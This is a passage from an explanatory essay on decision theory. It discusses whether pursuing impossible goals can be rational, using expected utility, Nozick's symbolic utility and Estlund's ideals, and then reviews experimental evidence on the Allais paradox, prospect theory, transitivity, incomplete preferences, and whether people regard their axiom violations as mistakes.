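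A second mathematician would score a proof at 12,000 instead of 12. She chose her university, her friends and her country because of the conjecture, while the first was fairly interested in it. Since the probability of a proof is zero, the attempt is also worth 0 to her (0 × 12,000 = 0), and under the model she should teach too. An observer who sees only their choices then cannot tell the two women apart.

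Some versions of the theory can't assign a value to P, so the second woman has no number to ignore. Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average over the histories in P, and calculating the weights means dividing by the probability of P, so the rule fails if that probability is zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method has a similar problem, because she has to judge what chance of a proof would be as good as teaching. She can say the words "a one-in-6,000 chance of a proof", but if no proof exists, it is hard to say what she is imagining.

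It may seem right that the number makes no difference, since someone who learns that a conjecture has no proof should probably stop trying to prove it. Laudan generalises this advice, saying that we regard people who earnestly attempt what they have strong reasons to think impossible as "bizarre, if not pathological". According to Cíntora's *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?* (2008), Robert Nozick required in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that a rational person have no desires she knows are impossible to fulfil, and no goal she knows she has no feasible route to. The advice is harder to accept when the goal is perfect justice, since few people would tell a reformer to give up because some injustice will always remain.

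### When she cannot rule it out

People who pursue impossible goals often don't know that the goals are impossible. Before squaring the circle was proved impossible in 1882, a geometer could reasonably assign some probability to achieving it. Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, argues that attempting the impossible is sometimes rational. His example is the hope that reason will one day unite science and mankind, which he considers very worthwhile and quite possibly impossible.

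The difference between the two mathematicians matters again if they are uncertain whether the conjecture has a proof. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that each woman would then have a 0.4 chance of finding one. If we ignore mistaken proofs, the attempt is worth q × 0.4 × u(P). The first woman should prefer it to teaching if 4.8q is greater than 2, that is, if q is above 5/12. The second should prefer it if q is above 1/2,400. If their colleague's argument leaves a 1% chance that a proof exists, the first should teach and the second should keep looking for a proof.

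Nicholas Rescher defended the pursuit of unattainable goals in *Ethical Idealism* (1987). According to McConnell (1989), in *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher holds that pursuing a goal with a tiny probability of success is no different in practice from pursuing one with no probability of success. McConnell thinks there is an important difference. Expected-utility theory supports McConnell when the goal is valuable enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a proof adds only 0.012 to the first woman's expected utility but 12 to the second's. If utilities had no upper limit, even the slightest doubt that a goal was impossible could justify a lifetime's work on it, which is one more reason to be wary of unbounded utilities.

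She might also prove that the conjecture has no proof, an outcome the table leaves out. Mathematicians value such results, as they valued Lindemann's. Someone who suspects that her goal is impossible, but isn't sure, may therefore still have a good reason to work on it.

An ideal reasoner would not be unsure in this way. Ordinary probability theory assigns 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and whether a conjecture follows from given axioms is a matter of logic. The mathematician's 0.2 therefore partly reflects limits in her reasoning, which the pure model does not allow for.

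### The satisfactions of trying

A utility function that sums experiences can easily give value to pursuing an impossible goal, because trying can feel good. Suppose a year of research feels like 0.3 to the mathematician and a year of teaching like 0.2. Ten years of research then add up to 3 and ten years of teaching to 2, whether or not the conjecture has a proof, so she should carry on with the research for the pleasure of it.

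Cíntora gives psychological reasons why these satisfactions may be large. An ideal that nobody can reach leaves people something to strive for, whereas those who achieve an ordinary goal often feel let down afterwards. A long struggle for an ideal can also give some people lasting self-respect.

But success may then lower the summed value of her experiences. Suppose she finds a proof after four years. The discovery brings joy worth 0.5, and the remaining six years feel flat, at 0.1 each. Her total is 4 × 0.3 + 0.5 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.3, which is less than the 3 she would have had if she had failed. If she cared only about the sum, she would have a reason not to finish the proof. A convincing delusion, like those in the experience machine, would be better still if it gave her the joy without the flat years.

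The sum also makes the conjecture replaceable. If a book of puzzles would give her feelings worth 0.31 a year, she should swap the conjecture for the puzzles. Most people who had devoted themselves to a conjecture would regard that as giving up. She may even get these feelings only if she is pursuing something else. St Simeon Stylites, a hermit in fifth-century Syria, spent decades on top of a tall column in search of salvation. Cíntora says this probably brought him enduring self-respect and the esteem of others, but only because he and his contemporaries believed that he was aiming at something beyond himself.

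A hedonist can accept this and say that Simeon did well to have the goal, since having it made his life feel better. That may be true, and it explains why wanting salvation was good for him, but it doesn't describe what he wanted.

### Getting closer

*Are Impossible Goals Rational?* (Cíntora, 2006) replies to Laudan by separating two kinds of impossible goal. Some can be neither reached nor approached, and Cíntora concedes that pursuing these may be irrational. Others, which he calls ideals, can be approached but not reached. He thinks Laudan confused promoting a goal with achieving it. If means need only bring a person closer to her goal to be rational, she can choose rationally between ways of pursuing an ideal, provided she can keep getting closer to it without any known limit.

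The model can be applied to an unreachable ideal when there is a good measure of closeness to it. Suppose an engineer wants an engine that turns all its heat into work. She scores each history by the percentage of heat that her engine converts. No possible history scores 100, but she can still compare designs by their expected scores. One design is certain to score 45, and another has an even chance of scoring 55 or 30, an average of 42.5, so she should choose the first.

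Laudan might say that her real goal is an attainable one, such as 45 per cent. Cíntora answers that an attainable substitute would lose much of the ideal's attraction, and that nobody knows in advance how close to the ideal is close enough. With a utility function, she doesn't have to decide what is close enough. She only needs to prefer 46 to 45, 47 to 46 and so on, and to decide how much of other things she would give up for each step.

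Most ideals have no scale like the engineer's. A natural substitute is to count how many of the ideal's features a history has. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) discusses a doctor who should make an incision and then sew it up. The values below are invented.

| What the doctor does | Parts of the ideal achieved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cuts nor sews | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Cuts but does not sew | 1 of 2 | −10 |
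| Cuts and sews | 2 of 2 | 10 |

If one condition of the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse. Economists call this the problem of second best, and Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the classic statement of it in 1956. For example, if the best treatment is to cut a patient open and then sew up the wound, a doctor who will not sew up the wound should not operate.

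In Estlund's political example, a society of highly impartial people might do best without institutions for compensating victims of injustice, because such institutions can encourage people to think like victims. Abolishing them in a society of partial people would look like a step towards the ideal, but it could be a disaster, leaving everyone further from what made the ideal attractive.

*Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995) traces these problems particularly to the habit of describing ideals by surface features, such as a market economy, a welfare safety net and open borders. We might do better to measure the goods those features are supposed to bring. But the problem returns if the value of one good depends on how much there is of another. The same failure of separability prevented us from valuing a life one decade at a time.

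A utility function over histories can handle second-best problems because it scores whole combinations of actions, so it can assign −10 to cutting without sewing. But the ideal alone doesn't determine that score. A reformer who knows only what a perfectly just society would be like doesn't yet know which of two unjust societies to prefer.

Rescher adds that the merits of a thing may have no common measure. According to McConnell, Rescher gives the example of a car, which can be fast, safe, reliable or economical. A designer who pursued only one of these ideals might produce a perfectly safe car with a top speed of 1.75 miles per hour. Rescher concludes that rational choice means balancing different goods rather than maximising utility, and McConnell considers this argument excellent. But the argument challenges the completeness axiom, and it applies to attainable goals as much as to impossible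 ones.

The mathematician can sometimes use closeness to her goal as well. Suppose she learns that the full conjecture has no proof but thinks she has a 0.6 chance of proving an interesting special case, which she would score at 4. If failure would leave her with F, the research has an expected utility of 2.4 and she should prefer it to teaching. She may value the special case only because it resembles the theorem she wanted, but for this decision the model treats her the same as a mathematician who never cared about the full conjecture and scores the special case at 4 for its own sake.

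### Aiming higher than one expects to reach

Rescher defends unattainable goals mainly by pointing to the effects of pursuing them. McConnell reports two versions of this defence. In one, the pursuit has useful by-products. A commander tries to win a hopeless battle because the attempt will impress his superiors, and people run for US president without expecting to win. In the other, aiming at the impossible improves the result. A police chief sets out to abolish corruption in her force and gets rid of most of it, which she would not have done with a more modest aim. *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry* (Rescher 2008) makes the same kind of case for the ideals that guide inquiry.

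Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. No such derivation exists, but their attempts led to non-Euclidean geometry. They did not know that the task was impossible, so this example supports working on goals that may be impossible more clearly than it supports Rescher's stronger claim.

The model can accommodate the police chief without giving any weight to a force with no corruption. Suppose aiming to remove all corruption leads her to remove 90 per cent, while aiming to remove 90 per cent leads her to remove 75. If she scores histories by the percentage removed, the first strategy scores 90 and the second 75. She should aim to remove all corruption, even though she can't, because her aim is part of her strategy and utility depends on what happens as a result.

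One might object that 90 per cent is then her real goal. Rescher replies that she can get 90 only if her goal is 100. His reply seems to describe correctly what she has in mind while she works, but it makes the ideal a tool, which she should drop if she finds a better one. An ideal agent would not need the tool, since it could take whatever steps remove the 90 per cent. The benefit of aiming high comes from human psychology, perhaps because people relax as they near a target.

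McConnell doubts that people can use the tool knowingly. It is hard to see how anyone can regard herself as pursuing a goal that she believes is unattainable. If the commander thinks the battle is hopeless, perhaps he only hopes to look as though he is trying to win. The doubt is strongest for goals that nobody can even approach. The police chief can work towards abolishing corruption by stopping one bribe at a time, even though she knows she won't finish. But the mathematician who knows that no proof exists cannot take even a first step towards one, so anything she writes down must serve some other purpose.

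### Acts that stand for something else

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, gives impossible goals a more direct role. In ordinary decision theory, an act gets its utility from the outcomes it may cause. Nozick thinks it can also have symbolic utility, which comes from what it stands for. A compulsive hand-washer may wash because washing symbolises being free of guilt. Men fought duels because duelling stood for honour, and a person may act ethically partly because doing so symbolises being a rational and unselfish creature. Nozick thinks symbolic acts can also let people achieve "in some sense" what is causally or conceptually impossible.

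He proposes that a person choose the act A with the highest decision-value:

DV(A) = Wc · CEU(A) + We · EEU(A) + Ws · SU(A)

CEU and EEU are the act's expected utilities according to causal and evidential decision theory, and SU is its symbolic utility. The three W's are weights. Nozick does not say how large they should be, and he allows them to differ between kinds of decision.

After the two mathematicians' colleague has shown that no proof exists, the causal and evidential expected utilities are both 0 for research and both 2 for teaching. Suppose that causal, evidential and symbolic utility have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that research symbolises possessing the proof, which gives it a symbolic utility of half the proof's utility. Teaching symbolises nothing.

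| | Symbolic utility of research | DV of research | DV of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof would be worth 12 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| A proof would be worth 12,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 1.6 |

The first should now teach and the second should carry on, so the difference between them affects their choices again. But the table depends on giving a utility to something impossible. Nozick credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with observing that it is unclear how to do this, and replies only that he would not rule out high utilities for incoherent situations. Nozick also leaves open how much utility passes from the thing symbolised to the act, and the half in this example is an assumption.

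Does someone who follows the formula still maximise expected utility? If the weights are fixed and symbolic utility depends only on the act, she does. Every history includes her acts, so we can add their symbolic value to the utility of the history. With a(h) for what she does in history h:

u*(h) = u(h) + k · SU(a(h)), where k = Ws / (Wc + We)

When the causal and evidential figures agree, the expected value of u* is DV divided by Wc + We, so her options have the same order under u* as under DV. In the example, k is 0.25. Research is worth 1.5 to the first mathematician and 1,500 to the second, compared with 2 for teaching.

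Nozick thinks symbolic utility is not always proportional to probability. A half chance of reaching a goal need not have half the goal's symbolic utility, and may not symbolise the goal at all. Certainty has symbolic value too, so raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 can matter more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. A risky attempt may also symbolise courage because it is risky.

We could still write a utility function for such a person by including the odds in the description of each history. "A proof after a one-in-five chance" would be a different outcome from "a proof after an even chance". But then each outcome could be a prize only at its own odds, so we could not test her preferences against the independence axiom. She would maximise expected utility only in the sense that any behaviour does. *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* points to a different relation.

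*Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008) argues that symbolic utility is part of the apparatus we use to construct expected utility, and does not reduce to expected utility. Ramsey measured a person's utilities with bets on propositions whose truth did not in itself matter to that person. Nozick likewise wants to measure ordinary utilities in situations where acts have no relevant symbolic connections. On both accounts, an observer has to recognise what an act means to someone before using that person's choices to measure anything else.

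Cíntora argues that symbolic utility contradicts Nozick's ban on impossible goals, since a lifelong struggle for an ideal can symbolise the kind of person someone wants to be. Nozick could reply that being that kind of person is attainable, so a rational person might strive for that without desiring the impossible result. This would make the two views consistent, but it replaces the ideal with a goal about oneself.

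We can test whether the symbol is what the mathematician wants by offering her one that requires less sacrifice. Nozick says a rational person whose symbolic act has terrible consequences would look for another that is almost as satisfying and does less harm. Suppose she could take a teaching post and keep a framed page of her old calculations on the wall. If the page expresses her devotion just as well, she should take the post. If she says the page would miss the point, she wants something more than a symbol.

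### Standards nobody will meet

All these proposals concern what an ideal can contribute to a choice. Estlund argues that a standard can be correct even if nobody will ever meet it. He is almost certain that he will never dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, although it would be easy to do. The fact that someone is unlikely to do something therefore does not show that they can't do it, or even that it is difficult. If people could behave justly but won't, they are at fault, and the standard is still correct. He calls a theory with such standards "hopeless" and insists that this is not a defect.

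We still have to decide what to do when people fall short. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to review a manuscript, but knows that if he accepts he will put it off. Suppose accepting and finishing is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting and delaying is worth −5. If he has a 0.05 chance of finishing, accepting is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25, which is less than 4, so he should decline. He also still ought to accept and write the review, since he is able to do both.

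The model can support either accepting or declining the review. If finishing the review is part of a strategy he can adopt, his best strategy is to accept and finish. If he has to predict his later conduct instead, he should decline. In both cases his utility function ranks the history in which he does his duty highest, however unlikely that history is.

An outcome's utility can matter even when its probability is zero or close to it. Suppose a citizen wants a government in which nobody ever favours a relative. Everyone could refrain from nepotism, as Estlund points out, but nobody can get everyone else to refrain. For her, other people's conduct is part of the world, and such a government has practically no chance whatever she does. The utility she assigns to it hardly affects her choices, but she can still use it to judge that the actual government is worse than it should be.

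Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do, so his defence covers honest government but not squaring the circle. Rescher holds that inability only removes blame, and that someone who cannot keep a promise through no fault of her own still ought to keep it. McConnell replies that saying morality requires the impossible also goes against common sense, and that Rescher needs a fuller theory to make his view convincing. G. A. Cohen suggested something weaker, that "she ought to do this if she can" can be true of a person whether or not she can do it. A utility function can represent that claim when the goal is a perfectly just society, which we can at least describe, but when the goal is a proof that logic rules out, there may be no history to assign a utility to.

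### The best available history and the ideal

Two police chiefs might each remove 90 per cent of the corruption in their forces, the most that any strategy could achieve. One is content, but the other regards every remaining bribe as a wrong. They may still rank all the attainable histories in the same way, and so make the same choices. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, no number on it marks the point at which a history becomes good enough. To represent their disagreement, we would have to add the unattainable history with no corruption and ask how far below it each chief places the actual one.

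A sum of experiences counts the second chief's dissatisfaction only as something bad. Suppose her dissatisfaction lowers the value of each year of her life by 0.5 and makes no difference to her work. If the sum were all that mattered, she should accept a treatment that made her content. She might refuse because she thinks dissatisfaction is the right response to bribery. A utility function over histories can represent her refusal by giving a higher score to histories in which she keeps her standard.

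A utility function over world histories can also represent the mathematician's preferences. Histories include what people think and want, so the function can rank ten years of honest, fruitless work on the conjecture above ten years of comfortable teaching, even if the teaching would feel better. But it records only how much she values those years. If someone asked her why she values them, she would talk about the proof, which is not in any of the histories she is ranking.

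## How far human choices obey the axioms

Even if all of a person's goals are attainable, she fits the model only if her preferences among lotteries obey its axioms. Economists and psychologists have tested this since the early 1950s, mostly by offering people gambles for money. They usually assume that people care about how much they win and how likely they are to win it. Without some such assumption, the model fits any behaviour.

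### Allais's choices

The most famous violations are of the independence axiom. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices to economists in Paris. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
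| 2A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because it makes them millionaires for certain. They also prefer 2B to 2A, because they will probably win nothing either way and 2B offers a much larger prize for a slightly smaller chance. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. If these people maximise expected utility, the first preference implies

u(1) > 0.89 · u(1) + 0.10 · u(5), and so 0.11 · u(1) > 0.10 · u(5)

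The second implies

0.10 · u(5) > 0.11 · u(1)

The two results contradict each other, so no utilities for money fit both preferences. As the table shows, 1A and 1B differ only in the last two columns, where they match 2A and 2B respectively. Within each pair, the 89 tickets in the first column give the same prize whichever option she takes, so by independence they should not affect her choice.

Economists usually explain caution about gambles by saying that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, this explains why someone might take £100 for certain over a one-in-five chance of £1,000. If £1,000 has only four times the utility of £100, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 times that of the certain £100. But diminishing utility can't explain Allais's pattern, because those choices contradict expected-utility theory whatever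 utilities we assign to the money.

Savage made the same choices when he first saw the problem. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then arranged the prizes by ticket number, noticed that only 11 tickets mattered in either choice, convinced himself that he had made an error, and changed his mind about the second choice. Allais, by contrast, thought that a reasonable person could look at the table and keep both preferences. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, stresses that Allais meant his example as an argument about "the rational man" and not the "real man".

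### The size of the effect

In 1979 Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published the choices that students and university staff made between hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. In one choice, 82 per cent of 72 people preferred 2,400 for certain to a lottery that paid 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and otherwise nothing. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 0.66 chance of 2,400 from both options. This left a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500, and 83 per cent now preferred the chance of 2,500. Sixty-one per cent made the majority choice both times, so the pattern holds for most of the individuals as well as for the group.

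In a second test, 80 per cent of 95 people preferred 3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Independence rules out this reversal too, because each new option amounts to a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding old one. Economists call the reversal the common ratio effect.

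Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, after converting the prizes to local currencies. They compared answers across pairs of questions, as Kahneman and Tversky had done in 1979. Of the 13 comparisons, 12 gave the original result in the pooled data, and ten did so in every country, including all those that tested the preference for certain outcomes. But 77 per cent of the separate results by question and country were weaker than the original.

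### When the effect weakens or reverses

Allais's paradox depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and called it a fragile finding. It appears more often when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky lottery makes the best and worst prizes equally likely. John List and Michael Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders made the inconsistent choices less often than students.

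People may also be avoiding the chance of getting nothing rather than seeking certainty itself. In Allais's first pair, only 1B can pay nothing, so both motives favour the same option. Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher separated the two motives in 2021 by adding a pair in which the 89 tickets paid 8 million. Neither option in that pair was certain, but one could still pay nothing. They found a significant aversion to winning nothing and no significant preference for certainty. Someone who avoids zero in this way still violates independence.

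A more serious challenge concerns the common ratio effect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If people sometimes choose carelessly, they will make more mistakes when less is at stake, so their choices in the second pair will be closer to an even split even if their preferences obey independence. In 2024 Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people online to value lotteries. The valuations gave no evidence of the systematic preference the effect suggests, although the same people showed the effect when they chose between lotteries.

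Carelessness is a less convincing explanation of the 1979 figures. Random slips should pull a majority of 80 per cent towards 50 per cent, but support for the safer option fell to 35 per cent. Still, an observer who sees two inconsistent choices should not assume that a stable preference lies behind both.

### How prospect theory fits the choices

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe such choices. In prospect theory, unlike expected-utility theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities.

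In the 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 · x^0.88. These are estimates for a typical participant. They make each extra pound matter slightly less, and a loss matter more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains, the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

The best prize, which has probability p, gets the weight w(p). Each lower prize gets the weight w(q) − w(r), where q is the probability of winning at least that much and r is the probability of winning more.

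We need only three values of the function for the choice between 2,400 and 2,500: w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. If we rescale the outcomes' values so that 2,400 is worth 100, then 2,500 is worth 103.7.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 | 0.334 × 103.7 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 100 | 92.4 |
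| 2,400 with probability 0.34 | 0.339 × 100 | 33.9 |
| 2,500 with probability 0.33 | 0.334 × 103.7 | 34.6 |

The theory therefore predicts both majority choices. Raising the chance of a prize from 0.33 to 0.34 adds only 0.005 to its weight, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088, so people will give up a good deal to remove the last one per cent of risk. The weighting function also overweights very small probabilities, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

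The reference point explains another result from 1979. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and then to choose between 500 more and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84 per cent took the 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 per cent took the gamble. Both groups were choosing between finishing with 1,500 and an even chance of finishing with 1,000 or 2,000. Someone who cares only about her final wealth should answer both questions the same way.

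In Ruggeri and colleagues' data, expected-utility theory could account for about 44 per cent of the paired answers and prospect theory for 91 per cent. Prospect theory was bound to do at least as well, because every pair of answers that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had also chosen the questions to expose violations of expected utility. The results were weakest for the claim that people who avoid risks with gains seek them with losses. One comparison testing this claim failed to replicate in the pooled data and replicated in only 16 per cent of the countries.

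### Cycles, or changes of mind?

Tversky looked for violations of transitivity in 1969. He used five lotteries, running from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so that people could hardly see the difference in chances between neighbouring lotteries. From 18 students he selected eight who seemed likely to make cyclical choices, and each compared every pair 20 times.

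Most of Tversky's subjects tended to prefer the larger prize when two lotteries were next to each other in the series, but the better odds when the lotteries came from opposite ends. He concluded that their preferences formed cycles. The mathematician used the same sort of rule for her teaching contracts when she ignored small differences in salary.

Tversky tested whether a person who usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this is the wrong test for someone whose preferences vary. Suppose a person ranks three lotteries in the order A, B, C on a third of the trials, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. She fails Tversky's test, although her ranking is transitive on every trial.

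They used a condition that such a person can meet. Whenever her ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. So, writing P(A, B) for how often she chooses A over B,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. If she had chosen each lottery over the next three-quarters of the time, in the same circle, the left side would be 1.25 and varying transitive rankings could not explain her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with transitive preferences that varied.

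Passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences were transitive. A person who held one cycle on half of the trials and the reverse cycle on the others would choose each option in a pair half the time, and would pass easily. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found a cycle, and the evidence for stable cycles is thin. Varying preferences are also a problem for the model, since it gives the agent one utility function throughout. A person who changes her ranking from minute to minute can lose money in a series of trades even if her ranking is transitive at every moment.

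### Paying not to choose

Since ordinary choices can't reveal gaps in people's preferences, experimenters have let people avoid choosing. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants pay a small fee to postpone a choice between lotteries. Someone who is indifferent between the lotteries has no reason to pay to postpone unless she expects to learn something or wants to keep her options open. Enough participants paid the fee to lead Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude in 2006 that preferences were significantly incomplete.

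Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl instead let participants use a random device to choose between bets. Participants faced a series of choices between a bet with unknown odds and a bet with known odds, which gradually improved. Each improvement works like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg. A person with complete preferences who always likes better odds should be indifferent at no more than one point in the series. Many participants used the device at several points in a row, as we would expect if they could not compare the bets.

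Some people may like to randomise. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked participants the same question three times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated, and 71 per cent changed their answer at least once. Some also paid for a coin toss to decide. They could have had complete preferences and liked a mixture of two lotteries better than either one, but that would violate independence, which implies that mixing a lottery with a worse one makes it worse. So the coin tosses are evidence against completeness or independence, but they do not show which one fails.

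Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people more directly whether they could rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their answers. About 40 per cent said at least once that they could not, but they said so infrequently. Participants' answers were less consistent when they were forced to choose. People are probably unable to rank their options more often when choosing between careers or ways of life, which have no common unit, than when the prizes are sums of money, as they were here.

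### A test of overall consistency

Economists can also test many of a person's choices together. In a 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel 25 problems each. In every problem the participant divided a budget between two accounts, whose prices changed from one problem to the next. A random draw then paid out one of the two accounts, with equal probability.

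Suppose someone can spend her budget on 100 tokens in account X, 50 in account Y, or any mix of the two that costs the same. She buys 20 in X and 40 in Y. In the next problem the prices are swapped, so her budget would buy 50 tokens in X or 100 in Y, and she buys 40 in X and 20 in Y. In each problem, the bundle she bought in the other would have cost only 80 per cent of her budget. Her first choice therefore implies that she prefers the first bundle, and her second implies the opposite.

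Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices of this kind fit some utility function that increases with every good if and only if they contain no such contradictions, either direct or through a chain of other bundles. His efficiency index measures how bad the contradictions are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget to the same fraction of its size before working out which bundles the person turned down. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradiction. It is 0.8 in the example and 1 for a perfectly consistent person.

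The average score in the Dutch study was 0.881. Many people were close to consistent, but few were perfectly consistent. Younger people and those with more education or higher incomes scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, though a third factor, such as patience with numbers, may explain part of this.

A person can score high without maximising expected utility. Someone who put everything in account X every time would score 1, even though putting everything in Y whenever X was the more expensive account would have given her the same odds of a larger prize. The test detects contradictory preferences, but consistent preferences that violate independence can pass.

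### Do people want to obey the axioms?

When Savage changed his mind, he wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people also see their violations as errors. They presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, as rules that could determine participants' choices between lotteries. About 85 per cent wanted each rule applied. To check that participants would not accept just any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about 10 per cent accepted these.

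The same people then chose lotteries for themselves, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

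The results for transitivity and independence differ, which these averages don't show. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people. The table gives percentages of the conflicts in each row, leaving out a few in which people changed something but stayed inconsistent.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
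| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0 | 50 | 23 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Its opposite | 29 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31 | 22 | 41 |

People who violated transitivity usually corrected their choices, and nobody changed a choice to fit the opposite of transitivity. Online participants changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit its opposite. Some may have been following whatever rule they had already accepted. Those who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to abandon the axiom, while higher scorers did either about equally often. So the revisions are good evidence that people regard violations of transitivity as mistakes, but poor evidence that they regard violations of independence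 as mistakes.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reconsidering mistakes*, after reanalysing the data and running a new experiment with 451 people. They find that people see violations of transitivity as mistakes, and also violations of the axiom that an option chosen from three should be chosen over either of the others alone. They find no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

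### A design that gives reasons on both sides

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) object that the original design favoured the axioms, because an axiom looks more sensible next to its absurd opposite and the abstract presentation gave people no hint of why they might want to break it. Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules, let everybody revise their choices, and used lotteries that could cause regret. One choice was between the following two lotteries, with prizes in euros.

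| Lottery | Probability 0.18 | Probability 0.20 | Probability 0.42 | Probability 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 0.2 chance of €30, but L1 gives a 0.42 chance of €9 and L2 only 0.38. L1 is therefore better by any rule that ranks a higher chance of a larger prize above a lower one. But someone who takes L1 may end up with nothing when she would have won €30 with L2. Graham Loomes and colleagues used the same lotteries in 1992 with prizes of £10 and £3, and 42 per cent of 90 people chose L2.

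Herweg and colleagues studied 237 people and four axioms, which gave 948 cases. In 59 per cent of these, the person never broke the axiom. Another quarter were violations that the researchers could classify. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the classified violations were intentional. Under the axiom closest to Allais's problem, changing a prize that two lotteries share should not change which one a person prefers. Only 40 per cent of participants accepted this axiom at the start, compared with 68 per cent for transitivity.

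The two experiments gave different results partly because they counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants revise their choices only if they had accepted the rule they broke, which left out those who had rejected it from the start. Herweg and colleagues included these people, but chose lotteries that made regret easy to imagine. Neither figure is likely to hold for violations in general.

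In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) gave 147 people choices like Allais's, with real payments, and then showed them the argument for Savage's version of independence. According to Herweg and colleagues, many people kept choices that broke the axiom. Paul Slovic and Tversky had found the same in 1974 with 29 people and hypothetical prizes.

Some people keep a choice because they can't be bothered to revise it, so keeping it does not prove that it is reasonable. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more conflicts unrevised towards the end of the session than at the start, though the difference was significant only in a version with more conflicts to revise. But if people understand the argument for an axiom and still reject the axiom, its defenders need to do more than repeat the argument.

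### Buchak's weight on the worst outcomes

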